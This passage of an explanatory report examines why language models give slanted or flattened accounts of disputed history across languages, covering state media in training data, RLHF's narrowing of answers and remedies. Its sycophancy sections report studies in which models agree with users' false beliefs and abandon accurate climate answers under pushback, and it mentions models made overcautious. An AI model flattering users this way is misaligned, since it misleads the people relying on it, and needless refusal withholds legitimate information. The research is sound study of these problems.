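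This is the best evidence that training text causes such differences, because the researchers changed the text themselves. But 6,400 documents at the end of training probably have more influence than the same documents scattered throughout. The experiment also measured attitudes to China's government, not accounts of the past. The same newspapers cover the Party's history, so a similar effect on answers about history seems likely, but someone would have to test it.

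Models already learn from this kind of text. In a large public collection of training data, Waight and colleagues found that 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched state-coordinated news. That was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from such news, which suggests that they had trained on it. Nine people compared the models' Chinese and English answers without knowing which was which, and they judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China in 75.3 percent of cases.

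Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on current models and found the same pattern. Across 38 countries, the less free the press was, the more the models' answers in the country's language favored its government compared with their answers in English. The correlation was very strong (−0.89), but it can't show that state newspapers are the cause. Where governments punish critics, ordinary people also write less criticism, so a model would have less of it to learn from.

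State outlets make up a much larger share of web text in some languages than in others. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted state outlets' pages in a widely used collection of web text. The outlets supplied 17.8 percent of the pages in Uyghur, 7.8 percent in Belarusian and 6.8 percent in Khmer, but 1.0 percent in Russian and 0.2 percent in Chinese. The Chinese figure is compatible with the 1.64 percent above because the count covered only the outlets' own websites, and Chinese newspapers and apps copy state news widely.

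Not all state media are propaganda. They supply 6.8 percent of the pages in Māori too, all from outlets that Li and colleagues class as editorially independent. A large share of government-controlled media also doesn't explain every bad answer. The government controls most of the Khmer outlets, but the claim that Vietnam created the Cambodian genocide has come mainly from opponents of the ruling party, which Vietnam brought to power in 1979. Llama probably learned the claim from sources the government doesn't control.

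Governments also publish for foreigners, so English text contains their accounts too. Li and colleagues analyzed about 216,000 English articles from Russian state media and 4,000 from Ukrainian state media. In one Russian article, Crimea "rejoined Russia", while in a Ukrainian one, Russia "annexed" it. Government-controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The latest jump came mostly because independent public broadcasters began blocking web crawlers. They may have good reasons to do so, but it leaves models with relatively more text from governments that allow crawling. Even so, controlled and independent state media together made up well under 1 percent of English pages.

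Web search can bring the same accounts into an answer after training. Earlier work found that models' answers about disputed territories varied with the language of the question. Li and colleagues gave four older models, including GPT-4o, state-media articles and asked which country each of 251 such territories belonged to. The answers varied most when the question in each language came with articles only from the corresponding country, especially articles written in English for foreigners. Mixing articles from all the claimants made the answers more alike, but it also moved them furthest from Wikipedia, which Li and colleagues used as the standard of accuracy. Wikipedia is an imperfect standard for disputes over sovereignty, but a model can clearly become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

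### Should the answers be identical in every language?

Some variation is useful. A Russian reader who grew up with Radio Day will probably want to know about Popov first, and a Ukrainian doesn't need an explanation of the word "Holodomor".

The facts should stay the same when the language changes. Hungary's own 1910 census recorded that a little over half the people of Transylvania spoke Romanian as their native language and nearly a third spoke Hungarian. An answer in either language should include those figures. Whether they make the region "predominantly Romanian" depends partly on what "predominantly" means, so even opposite yes-or-no answers can reflect a difference in emphasis. But a Persian answer that treats an ongoing war as hypothetical is factually wrong. A model also makes a factual error when it presents a question as open in one language and settled in another, because the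 state of the evidence doesn't depend on who is asking.

Some word choices change only the tone of an account, while others also change its factual claims. "Rejoined" and "annexed" make different claims about Crimea. In 2014 Russian troops took control of the peninsula before the referendum there, and the UN General Assembly declared by 100 votes to 11 that the referendum had no validity. A model answering in Russian can explain that Russia calls this a reunification, but it shouldn't adopt the term as its own in Russian and drop it in Ukrainian.

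A difference in emphasis becomes flattening when an answer leaves out a rival account. In languages other than Russian, about half the answers about the invention of radio didn't mention Popov, and their readers couldn't tell that a Russian answer would probably have named him. One way to judge a pair of answers is to ask whether someone who read only one would learn the main facts and that the other account exists.

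Buyl and colleagues object to correcting models toward neutrality because every standard of neutrality comes from some culture. They think regulators should instead require openness about design choices and prevent a few models from dominating. Their objection is persuasive for value judgments, such as whether Snowden deserves admiration, but much less so for factual questions, such as how many people died in a famine. A variety of models also helps only people who consult more than one, and it doesn't stop a single model from giving Russians and Ukrainians different accounts with no notice that they differ.

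The simplest way to make answers the same in every language would be to write them all in English and translate them. That would have helped the Persian speakers who asked about the war, and ADL argues that a model should use what it has learned in English whatever the language of the question. But it would make answers about the history of inventions worse, because Portuguese speakers would hear less about Santos-Dumont and Chinese speakers less about Bi Sheng, while English speakers would learn nothing new. Identical answers can also be equally slanted. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favored the Chinese government in both Chinese and English.

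It would be better for answers in each language to include information from sources in other languages. An answer about the radio, in any language, could say that Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895, that Marconi applied for a patent in 1896 and built a business on it, and that Russians usually credit Popov and Italians Marconi.

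## How does training on human preferences favor a single narrative?

A model learns several accounts of most disputed events during pretraining, roughly in proportion to how often people have written each one down. The usual method of post-training on human preferences can then turn one account's modest lead into near-total dominance.

### Reward minus a penalty

Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the chatbot to write high-scoring answers. With nothing to restrain it, the chatbot might drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly, so the training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

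average reward − β × drift

Drift is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if training has changed nothing. The number β sets the price of drifting. The problem has an exact solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 100 percent.

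Suppose a pretrained model attributes Japan's surrender in 1945 to the atomic bombs in 60 percent of its answers, to the Soviet attack in 30 percent, and to the naval blockade in 10 percent. The reward model scores these answers 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7, and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, is 0.1. Multiplying each share by exp(score/β) gives weights of about 13,216 for the bombs, 894 for the Soviet attack and 110 for the blockade, so the new shares are 93, 6 and 1 percent. The weaker the penalty, the further the shares move from the original split toward the bombs.

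| Explanation | Before training | Reward | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs | 60% | 1.0 | 65% | 93% | 99% |
| Soviet attack | 30% | 0.8 | 27% | 6% | 1% |
| Blockade | 10% | 0.7 | 8% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The raters don't need strong opinions for this to happen. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the standard model of such comparisons, in which a reward gap of 0.2 means that about 55 percent of raters prefer the first answer to the second. In the example, that slim majority raises the ratio of the bombs to the Soviet attack from 2:1 to about 15:1.

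Training also doesn't help the rarer of two accounts when raters like both equally. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers with the same reward keep the ratio they had before training, however heavily training penalizes departures from the original model (the weight β). They argue that the loss of variety therefore comes from the training objective itself, since even a model that met it perfectly would lose variety.

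Real training only approximates this solution, and developers choose their own reward scales and penalties, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size in any actual chatbot. The effect depends heavily on what raters prefer, and it can also make a neglected account more common. If the raters scored the blockade 1.0 and the bombs 0.7, the blockade would rise from 10 percent to about 59 percent. A developer could use this to correct a model that had learned the Soviet story about Katyn from old books.

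### Raters' preference for familiar text

Human raters seem to like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*, and connect it to findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and judge easily read statements to be truer. They treat the reward as an answer's real usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the model before preference training, which represents how typical the text is.

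Putting that reward into the solution above adds a factor of exp(α × log(old probability) / β), which is the old probability raised to the power α/β. The formula already contained the old probability once, so its power is now 1 + α/β. When α is positive, this power is greater than one, and probability shifts from rare answers to common ones.

If raters think the three explanations of Japan's surrender are equally useful and α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent and rescaling them gives 78, 20 and 2 percent. If α is twice β, the shares become 89, 11 and less than half a percent. This happens because raters find the usual answer slightly more comfortable to read, even though none of them believes that the bombs are the better explanation.

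To check whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from another.

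This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but weaker evidence about why. Clear, well-organized writing is also more predictable, so raters may have been rewarding the clarity. An American rater would probably find "Marconi invented the radio" more natural than a sentence crediting Popov, but HelpSteer is a general dataset and doesn't test that.

Raters are also responsible for only part of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked successive versions of one open model, Tulu 3, to continue poems, and scored how much the results differed. The score fell from 45.4 percent for the pretrained model to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then to 10.8 percent after training on preferences. About 70 percent of the loss therefore came before the model was trained on raters' comparisons.

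Fine-tuning does not always narrow the range of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers vary more than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring answers closer to that data whether they start out too varied or too uniform.

### One answer is not the same as one account

Research on lost variety mostly compares many answers to the same question. Flattening concerns what a single answer contains, and either problem can occur without the other.

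Suppose two models are each asked 100 times why Japan surrendered. The first names only one cause in each answer, with one cause appearing 60 times, another 30 and a third 10. The second gives the same answer every time, setting out all three causes with the evidence for each. Users learn about the dispute only from the second model, even though its answers don't vary, because each user of the first sees a single account.

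The reward formula scores whole answers, and preference training pushes a model toward one kind of answer, which may contain one account or several. If raters prefer answers that lay out the rival accounts, training will make those answers dominant.

The favored answer may also contain no narrative at all. A model could settle on "The reasons for Japan's surrender are complex, and historians continue to debate them." Few raters would object to this sentence, and it could be adapted to almost any event. For Hiroshima, it is a bland flattening of the history. For the Armenian genocide, the same formula creates false balance. Counting how often a model names a single cause would miss both problems.

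*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on requests where every option should have come up equally often. The models produced the same option more than 94 percent of the time, although they could describe the whole range when asked. This is mildly encouraging for history, because a user who gets one account may be able to get the others by asking the same model.

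Guey and colleagues found that current models differed widely in how they credited disputed inventions, even after allowing for the length of their answers, so the models have also not converged on single accounts of these inventions. They conclude that this behavior depends on design choices that developers could change.

### How alike are the answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar language models' answers are in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The study gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same nine-word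 motto for a page about success and wealth.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Jiang and colleagues had used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, and those pairs have a similarity score of only about 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs of the original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains.

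The metaphor for time was also an unusually favorable example. In new tests with 15 models, 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river, but answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 subjects tested. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people asked today would make the same comparison.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compares fiction that 10 models wrote from a Reddit writing forum's prompts with stories by the forum's members. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the members' stories. A typical model story was similar to individual human stories, but the models together lacked the range of the human writers.

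Sameness is a loss in itself when models write stories, but whether it is a problem in answers about history depends on what the answers agree about. If every model replies that Soviet forces shot the Polish officers at Katyn, the agreement reflects the evidence. A similarity score could be just as high if 25 models repeated the same myth.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied history more directly by counting factual claims. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, most of which were historical events or important figures from 12 countries. Software split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The team then calculated how many equally common claims would give the same diversity as the actual mixture. On this scale, the three explanations of Japan's surrender count as about 2.5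 accounts before training and 1.3 afterward.

By this measure, diversity has risen over the past three years in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5, the most diverse model, scored 2,621, while the top pages of a Google search scored 3,110. Giving models web pages to draw on raised their scores. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, possibly because they memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same claims. For five of eight countries, the claims in models' English answers matched English Wikipedia more than the country's own Wikipedia, and no country showed the reverse.

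The rising scores give good reason to doubt that models are steadily narrowing what people can learn. But the measure counts false claims along with true ones, so a model that invented more details would look more diverse. It also pools answers to 200 requests, although most people make only one.

None of these studies compares a model's account of a disputed event before and after preference training. The evidence that such training narrows a model comes from poems, stories, opinions and mathematics. For history, researchers have shown that finished models often sanitize events and that GPT-4o's summaries leaned liberal by default. Preference training probably contributed to both, but pretraining text also contains plenty of euphemism and slant.

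### Answer keys, caution and official lines

Developers also train models on questions with a single correct answer, such as mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β at 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 22,000. Developers want this for arithmetic, but if someone used the same method with a history quiz whose key credited only Marconi, the model would almost never credit only Popov. Ulloa and colleagues tested models with an answer key that requires "yes" to whether the Holodomor was genocide. Training on a key like that would teach a model to leave out Ronald Suny's view.

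Even an answer key that accepted several answers might not preserve them all. In theory, equally rewarded answers stay in their original ratio. In practice, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that can't reach the ideal mixture can still earn nearly the full reward by repeating one acceptable answer, and may end up doing so if the penalty for departing from the original model is weak. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximizing average reward itself causes this narrowing, even when a model explores well. Both papers concern learning in general, so applying their results to history quizzes is an inference.

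Caution can make the blandest answer score highest. Suppose nine out of ten raters give a plain account of a massacre 1.0, and the tenth, who finds it offensive, gives it −1.0. Its average is 0.8. If all ten give a vague account 0.85, the vague account wins, although nine of the ten preferred the plain one. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* lists refusals to share diverse opinions among the dangers of a narrower range of model output, and attributes the narrowing mainly to the training that aligns models with human preferences. Developers can also make a model more cautious than they intended, as Google did with Gemini.

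A government can deliberately make the training signal one-sided. Post-training is an obvious way for Chinese companies to pass their regulators' tests, though little is public about how they do it. The effects of state media in pretraining text are much better documented.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) examines one-sided training using everyday dilemmas instead of politics. Each dilemma offered two reasonable choices that reflected opposing values, such as individual freedom and loyalty to the group. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side, then tested them on new dilemmas. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the favored side nearly every time. The preference carried over to subjects left out of the training, such as work and family, and to answers in the models' own words.

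The models also got worse at presenting the other side on request. At first they followed instructions to answer from either point of view. As training went on, they increasingly gave the favored answer whichever side the user asked for, and the decline was faster when the penalty for drifting was weaker. This was usually because the models could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the view the user had described, not because they refused to give it. Their ability to argue for the other side in their own words lasted longer, then declined too.

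If history works the same way, a model trained toward a ministry's version of 1915 might not be able to explain the Armenian account accurately to a user who asked for it. Dierking and colleagues made the training entirely one-sided to isolate its effect, but commercial training mixes many aims, so an ordinary chatbot probably loses less of this ability. A model that has to pass a censor's test is trained more strongly toward one side on the subjects the censor cares about.

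### Sycophancy and neutrality

Preference training also rewards agreement with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found people tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs in a public dataset from Anthropic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on human preferences makes sycophancy worse. If the penalty for drifting from the original model is strong, the condition is that, among the answers the model would have given anyway, those that agree with the user's false belief earn a higher average reward than those that correct it. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behavior in every setup tested.

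The effect also depends on how likely the model was to agree before this training. If agreement earns 0.2 more reward than correction and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 7.4. A model that would have agreed half the time now agrees 88 percent of the time, and one that would have agreed 1 percent of the time now agrees 7 percent of the time. This might help explain why models are better at resisting Holocaust denial than distorted accounts of Guinea or North Korea. Their training data contains a great deal about the Holocaust, so they start out unlikely to agree with a denier.

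Extensive training data on a subject doesn't guarantee that a model will keep giving accurate answers about it. Climate change is among the most thoroughly documented subjects, yet IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. The "eventually" in the title can cover both models that give in at once and models that hold out for many rounds, and a model that holds out is much less likely to mislead an ordinary user.

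A sycophantic model can give each user only the narrative that user already favors. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a study in which models endorsed whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented. A Turkish and an Armenian user could each conclude that the chatbot shares their view of the events of 1915.

More often, perhaps, a sycophantic model retreats only halfway, into the kind of false balance that Kryshtal found when users asked for "balance".

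Training for neutrality can also push models toward one standard answer. Developers want models to treat political questions even-handedly. A rater or model judge can easily check whether an answer gives two sides similar space, but needs to know the subject to check whether the evidence for them is similar. If the reward depends only on space, the symmetrical answer scores best for Katyn as well as for Hiroshima.

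When a user denies an established atrocity, sycophancy and the habit of treating two sides equally both push an accurate answer toward false balance. If the user accepts the established account, agreement would keep the answer accurate, but equal treatment would weaken it. A developer who measures only one of these tendencies could easily make the other worse. Training a model to resist every objection would reduce sycophancy, but it would also make the model ignore good evidence from users.

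### Remedies in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues had models write five responses to a request and attach a probability to each. In creative writing, the responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when the models wrote one at a time, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. On simple factual questions with many correct answers, such as naming an American state, the models covered more of the possible answers, and almost all the answers they gave were still correct.

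Other prompts have worked less well. Thennal and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or making their choice of words more random, barely helped with stories. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* also found simple changes to prompts and sampling insufficient. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as asking for something original or casting the model as a poet. The answers became more varied by the study's main measures, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase. Asking for several answers together seems to work better than asking for one unusual answer, probably because the model can take its earlier answers into account.

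For history, the probabilities a model attaches to its responses can mislead. When Zhang and colleagues asked for American states, the probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. If the same holds for explanations of a famine, the numbers will reflect how often people have written each explanation, including people paid by a government to write it. A reader could easily mistake "60 percent" for a measure of the evidence. One version of the prompt asks only for responses with a probability below 10 percent. This works well for getting original jokes, but on the Holocaust it could produce denial. A user would do better to ask which historians hold each view and on what evidence.

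*The Rashomon Wikipedia* tested four prompts on a real historical dispute over Vlad the Impaler's night attack on the Ottoman sultan's camp in 1462. The researchers extracted conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles and had a model combine them under each prompt. Another model then graded each summary from 0 to 1 for neutrality and for preserving the conflict.

| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
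|---|---|---|
| Summarize the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict and attribute each claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the plain instruction, the model often flattened the disagreement by choosing one side's version, for instance on whether the attack had succeeded, even though it had been given both accounts. The other three instructions all fixed this, so the exact wording may matter less than giving the model some reason to keep the disagreement. One event and a model judge are weak evidence, but the gap between 0.47 and 0.95 is large.

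A perfect score means only that the summary reported both sides without endorsing either. The researchers chose that definition deliberately and note that preserving a conflict over facts doesn't make both claims equally valid. For Katyn, the best-scoring instruction, which tells the model not to resolve the dispute, would produce "Soviet sources blame the Germans, Polish sources blame the Soviets." For a settled question, the prompt would also have to ask what the evidence shows.

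### Remedies in training

It would be better still if models offered several accounts without being asked. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to do this for everyday moral situations. Each situation came with a list of reasonable perspectives that a model had written and people had reviewed. The reward was higher when an answer covered more of the list and repeated itself less.

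On a test of how well answers covered the listed perspectives, a model with three billion parameters averaged 16.6 when asked an ordinary question and 27.2 when told to give several perspectives. After the training, it averaged 46.7 without being told to. This training helps correct the loss of perspectives within a single answer, and it shows that the reward formula can favor several accounts when answers are rewarded for including them.

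A historical version would need lists written by people who know the evidence. It would also need a different reward, because the current one goes up when the model covers each perspective but not when it says how well supported each one is. If a denier's claim got onto the list, the model would get a higher reward for including it as one more reasonable view.

Two other methods adjust the mix of views across many answers. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the model rarely gives, until all good answers are equally likely. In the example of Japan's surrender, with β at 0.1, the answer crediting the blockade would need about 0.18 more reward than the one crediting the bombs to become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language tasks and molecule design. Dierking and colleagues let the developer set a target for how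 often each view should appear, and add a second penalty for missing it. At a halfway setting, a target of 60, 30 and 10 percent would change the trained model's 93, 6 and 1 percent to about 82, 15 and 3. In their first experiments, the mix of views moved closer to the target while training succeeded on a separate goal.

Neither method suits history very well if each answer still gives only one account. A student who happens to get the account about the blockade is no better informed than one who gets the account about the bombs. Making all accounts equally likely would also be false balance wherever the evidence is unequal. A target of 60, 30 and 10 requires someone to decide how much weight each account deserves, but it at least records that decision, so historians could object to it.

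Restoring a model's lost ability to voice other views looks easier. Dierking and colleagues took the Llama models that could no longer present the opposing side and briefly trained them on one task, identifying which of two answers expressed a given view. The models' success at following instructions to take either side rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while their default preference mostly stayed the same. The training questions resembled the test questions, which may account for some of the recovery. Still, a developer could keep a well-supported account as the default and restore the model's ability to explain competing accounts.

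Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. The correction penalizes answers that endorse a user's false belief, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. That is easy when a user says the Holocaust never happened. But whether the Holodomor was genocide is an open question, and penalizing agreement with a user who says it was would push the model toward Suny's side only because the user took the other.

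## Can models weigh conflicting documents as historians do?

Most of these remedies depend on someone deciding in advance how well the evidence supports each account. Developers would have less to decide if models could judge the evidence themselves, but judging evidence is a different skill from remembering history. A model may know the date of the fight at Lexington and still trust a 1963 textbook over an officer's diary. It may also interpret two letters well even if its training text barely mentions the event they describe. Many tests of models' historical ability measure only memory, or mix the two skills.

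### Exams

HiST-LLM, a 2024 test, measures memory. Its 36,577 multiple-choice questions ask whether a characteristic was present or absent in a named society during a given period, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46 percent, according to PsyPost's *AI models struggle with expert level global history knowledge*. Guessing would have scored about 25 percent. Developers have replaced that model several times since, so its score is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

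Newer models do extremely well on a school history exam. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving history exams from 2023 to 2025, which combine short questions about texts, maps and pictures with a long essay. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2 percent, while human candidates averaged 44.1 percent. But on short questions that came with only a text, the models ranged from 69.4 to 96.8 percent, and six of the eight did worse on Polish history than on world history, by up to 10.8 points.

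The high essay marks are weak evidence of sound historical judgment. Some topics stated a thesis that candidates should have rejected or accepted only in part, such as the claim that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 argued for the thesis in two-thirds of these essays. Those essays averaged 14.68 points out of 15, while the ones that rejected or qualified the thesis averaged 14.69. The marking scheme evidently rewards fluent writing whether or not the argument is sound. A student who asks a chatbot a loaded question may get a fluent defense of its premise.

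*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a much harder test on the Chinese imperial examination, which selected officials for some 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions and 10,891 grading criteria, and a language model graded the answers against those criteria. Excluding the essays in period style, the best of 18 models scored 28 out of 100, Gemini 3 Pro scored 27, and GPT-5.2 scored no more than 14. No model met more than 38 percent of the criteria for reasoning from evidence. On the criteria for integrating different viewpoints, the best model met 23 percent and most met 12 percent or less.

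Gao and colleagues conclude that models are poor at resolving conflicting historical records, but their test is weak evidence for this. Their sample questions include no documents, so a model must recall the evidence before reasoning from it. Only 97 of the criteria concern viewpoints, and the historians discarded highly contested questions because they couldn't set stable criteria for them. About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test. The best models were competitive with them on the reasoning questions, but fell far behind historians with reference books on defining terms and stating facts. The low scores therefore reflect gaps in specialized knowledge at least as much as bad reasoning.

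### Do scores fall as questions become more open?

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five tests of models' historical abilities. Scores fell sharply as the tests moved from multiple choice to open-ended answers, from Western to global history, and from questions that models might have seen in training to new ones. Hutchinson concludes that models recognize patterns well but cannot yet reason historically. The format matters partly because question-and-answer pairs make it possible to give each model a numerical score, as the historian Dan Cohen notes of one history test.

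The Polish results do not fit this argument easily. The exams require mostly written answers, yet models score far higher on them than on the multiple-choice HiST-LLM. Hutchinson submitted the article in November 2025, before GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. But newer models are only part of the explanation, because GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged about 86 percent on the same Polish papers. A school exam is easier than a question about the institutions of an obscure ancient kingdom, whatever the format.

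Hutchinson's other two patterns are better supported. Most models did worse on Polish history than on world history, and models may have trained on the exam papers and answers, which are online. But the Chinese test does little to support the conclusion that models can recognize but not reason, since the models came closer to historians in reasoning than in facts. Comparing different tests can't show whether that conclusion is right, because the tests differ in subject and difficulty as well as in format.

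### Who wrote the document?

The historians Wineburg studied checked who wrote a document before they read it. Models are given the attribution too, but it may not affect their answers. In 2024 Alexander Wan and colleagues found that models choosing between conflicting web pages relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored signs of quality that people care about, such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

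In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 downloadable models two tables that described the same invented person, place or event but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the attribution changed the model's answer. The models generally favored government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

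This ranking is sensible for someone's date of birth but poor for much contested history. It would place the Soviet government above Polish families on Katyn, and the British Colonial Office above former detainees on Kenya. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that interest groups can capture institutions and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than officials. A historian would ask what each agency had to gain or lose, which a general ranking of sources can't take into account.

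A model may also recognize the better source without relying on it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 scenarios for *What Counts as Evidence?* in which sources disagreed about something such as a schedule or an object's location. In one test, trusted checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports and four of the other's eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which account it supported. They then swapped the records between the two sources. A model that relied entirely on past accuracy would change its choice every time, a shift of 100 percentage points.

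| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Shift when the records were swapped | Shift when reports had separate origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
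| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but Qwen3.8 made the same choices regardless of which source it was. Some models responded to irrelevant features instead. Reversing the order of the reports shifted an older Qwen model's choices by about 44 points.

Instructions can help models weigh conflicting documents. In one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, restating the facts about each source raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to about 26. Organizing those facts into a ledger added nothing, but a rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to 64. The same instructions did almost nothing for a smaller model. A user with a capable model may therefore get a better answer by asking it to describe each source's reliability and then use that description when it judges the conflict.

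Historians rarely have a reliability score, such as seven out of eight, for a witness, so they have to judge reliability from the person's position, motives and opportunity to see what happened. Neither experiment tested whether a model gives extra weight to an admission that hurts the writer's own side, such as the one in Lieutenant Barker's diary. Results from journalism suggest that this kind of judgment is harder for models than identifying a source. In Santa Clara University's *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026), all the models were at least 80 percent accurate at picking out the names, titles and types of sources in news stories, but none got above 56 percent at marking how a story justified its use of a source.

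### When was it written, and what did the words mean?

One Polish exam question asked which of three documents was the oldest. The models generally recognized the documents, but only three of the eight put them in the right order every time. GPT-5.4 did so in one of its three attempts, and the other four models never did.

Trzoss and colleagues describe a recurring fault they call source decontextualization, in which a model reasons from what a source says without treating it as something a person wrote at a particular time. In their main example, models had to decide which of two passages from a chronicle described later events, and six models failed in every attempt. The example is not ideal, because the examiners told candidates to justify their answer with information from the passages, so a model that compared the passages' contents was following instructions, though badly. The question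 about the oldest document is better evidence of the fault.

Models also have trouble with words whose meaning has changed. Gao and colleagues found that most models couldn't tell how a concept differed from one Chinese dynasty to another. A reader needs this kind of knowledge to see that Joseph Warren used "slavery" to mean British rule.

Imitating a past writer is a separate skill. When Gao and colleagues asked for an essay in the style of a Qing dynasty candidate, the best model scored 87 out of 100. But *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that prompting the leading models of the time to write as people of a past period did not produce convincing results. The Qing essay had strict rules of form, which a model can learn from handbooks and old papers. Leaving out everything that people learned afterward is harder. A small model trained only on books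 from 1880 to 1914 avoids later ideas, but it writes less fluently and coherently than people of the period did. A museum chatbot speaking as a colonist of April 1775 may therefore express support for independence too early.

### Do three reports mean three sources?

Historians look for agreement between documents, but agreement means little if one document copies another. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four models whether false claims about invented people were true. The models saw one news report making the claim, three identical reprints from different outlets, or three differently worded reports. In another version, the reprints came with a note saying they were all the same wire story and counted as one source. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claim.

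| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three different wordings | Three reprints with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

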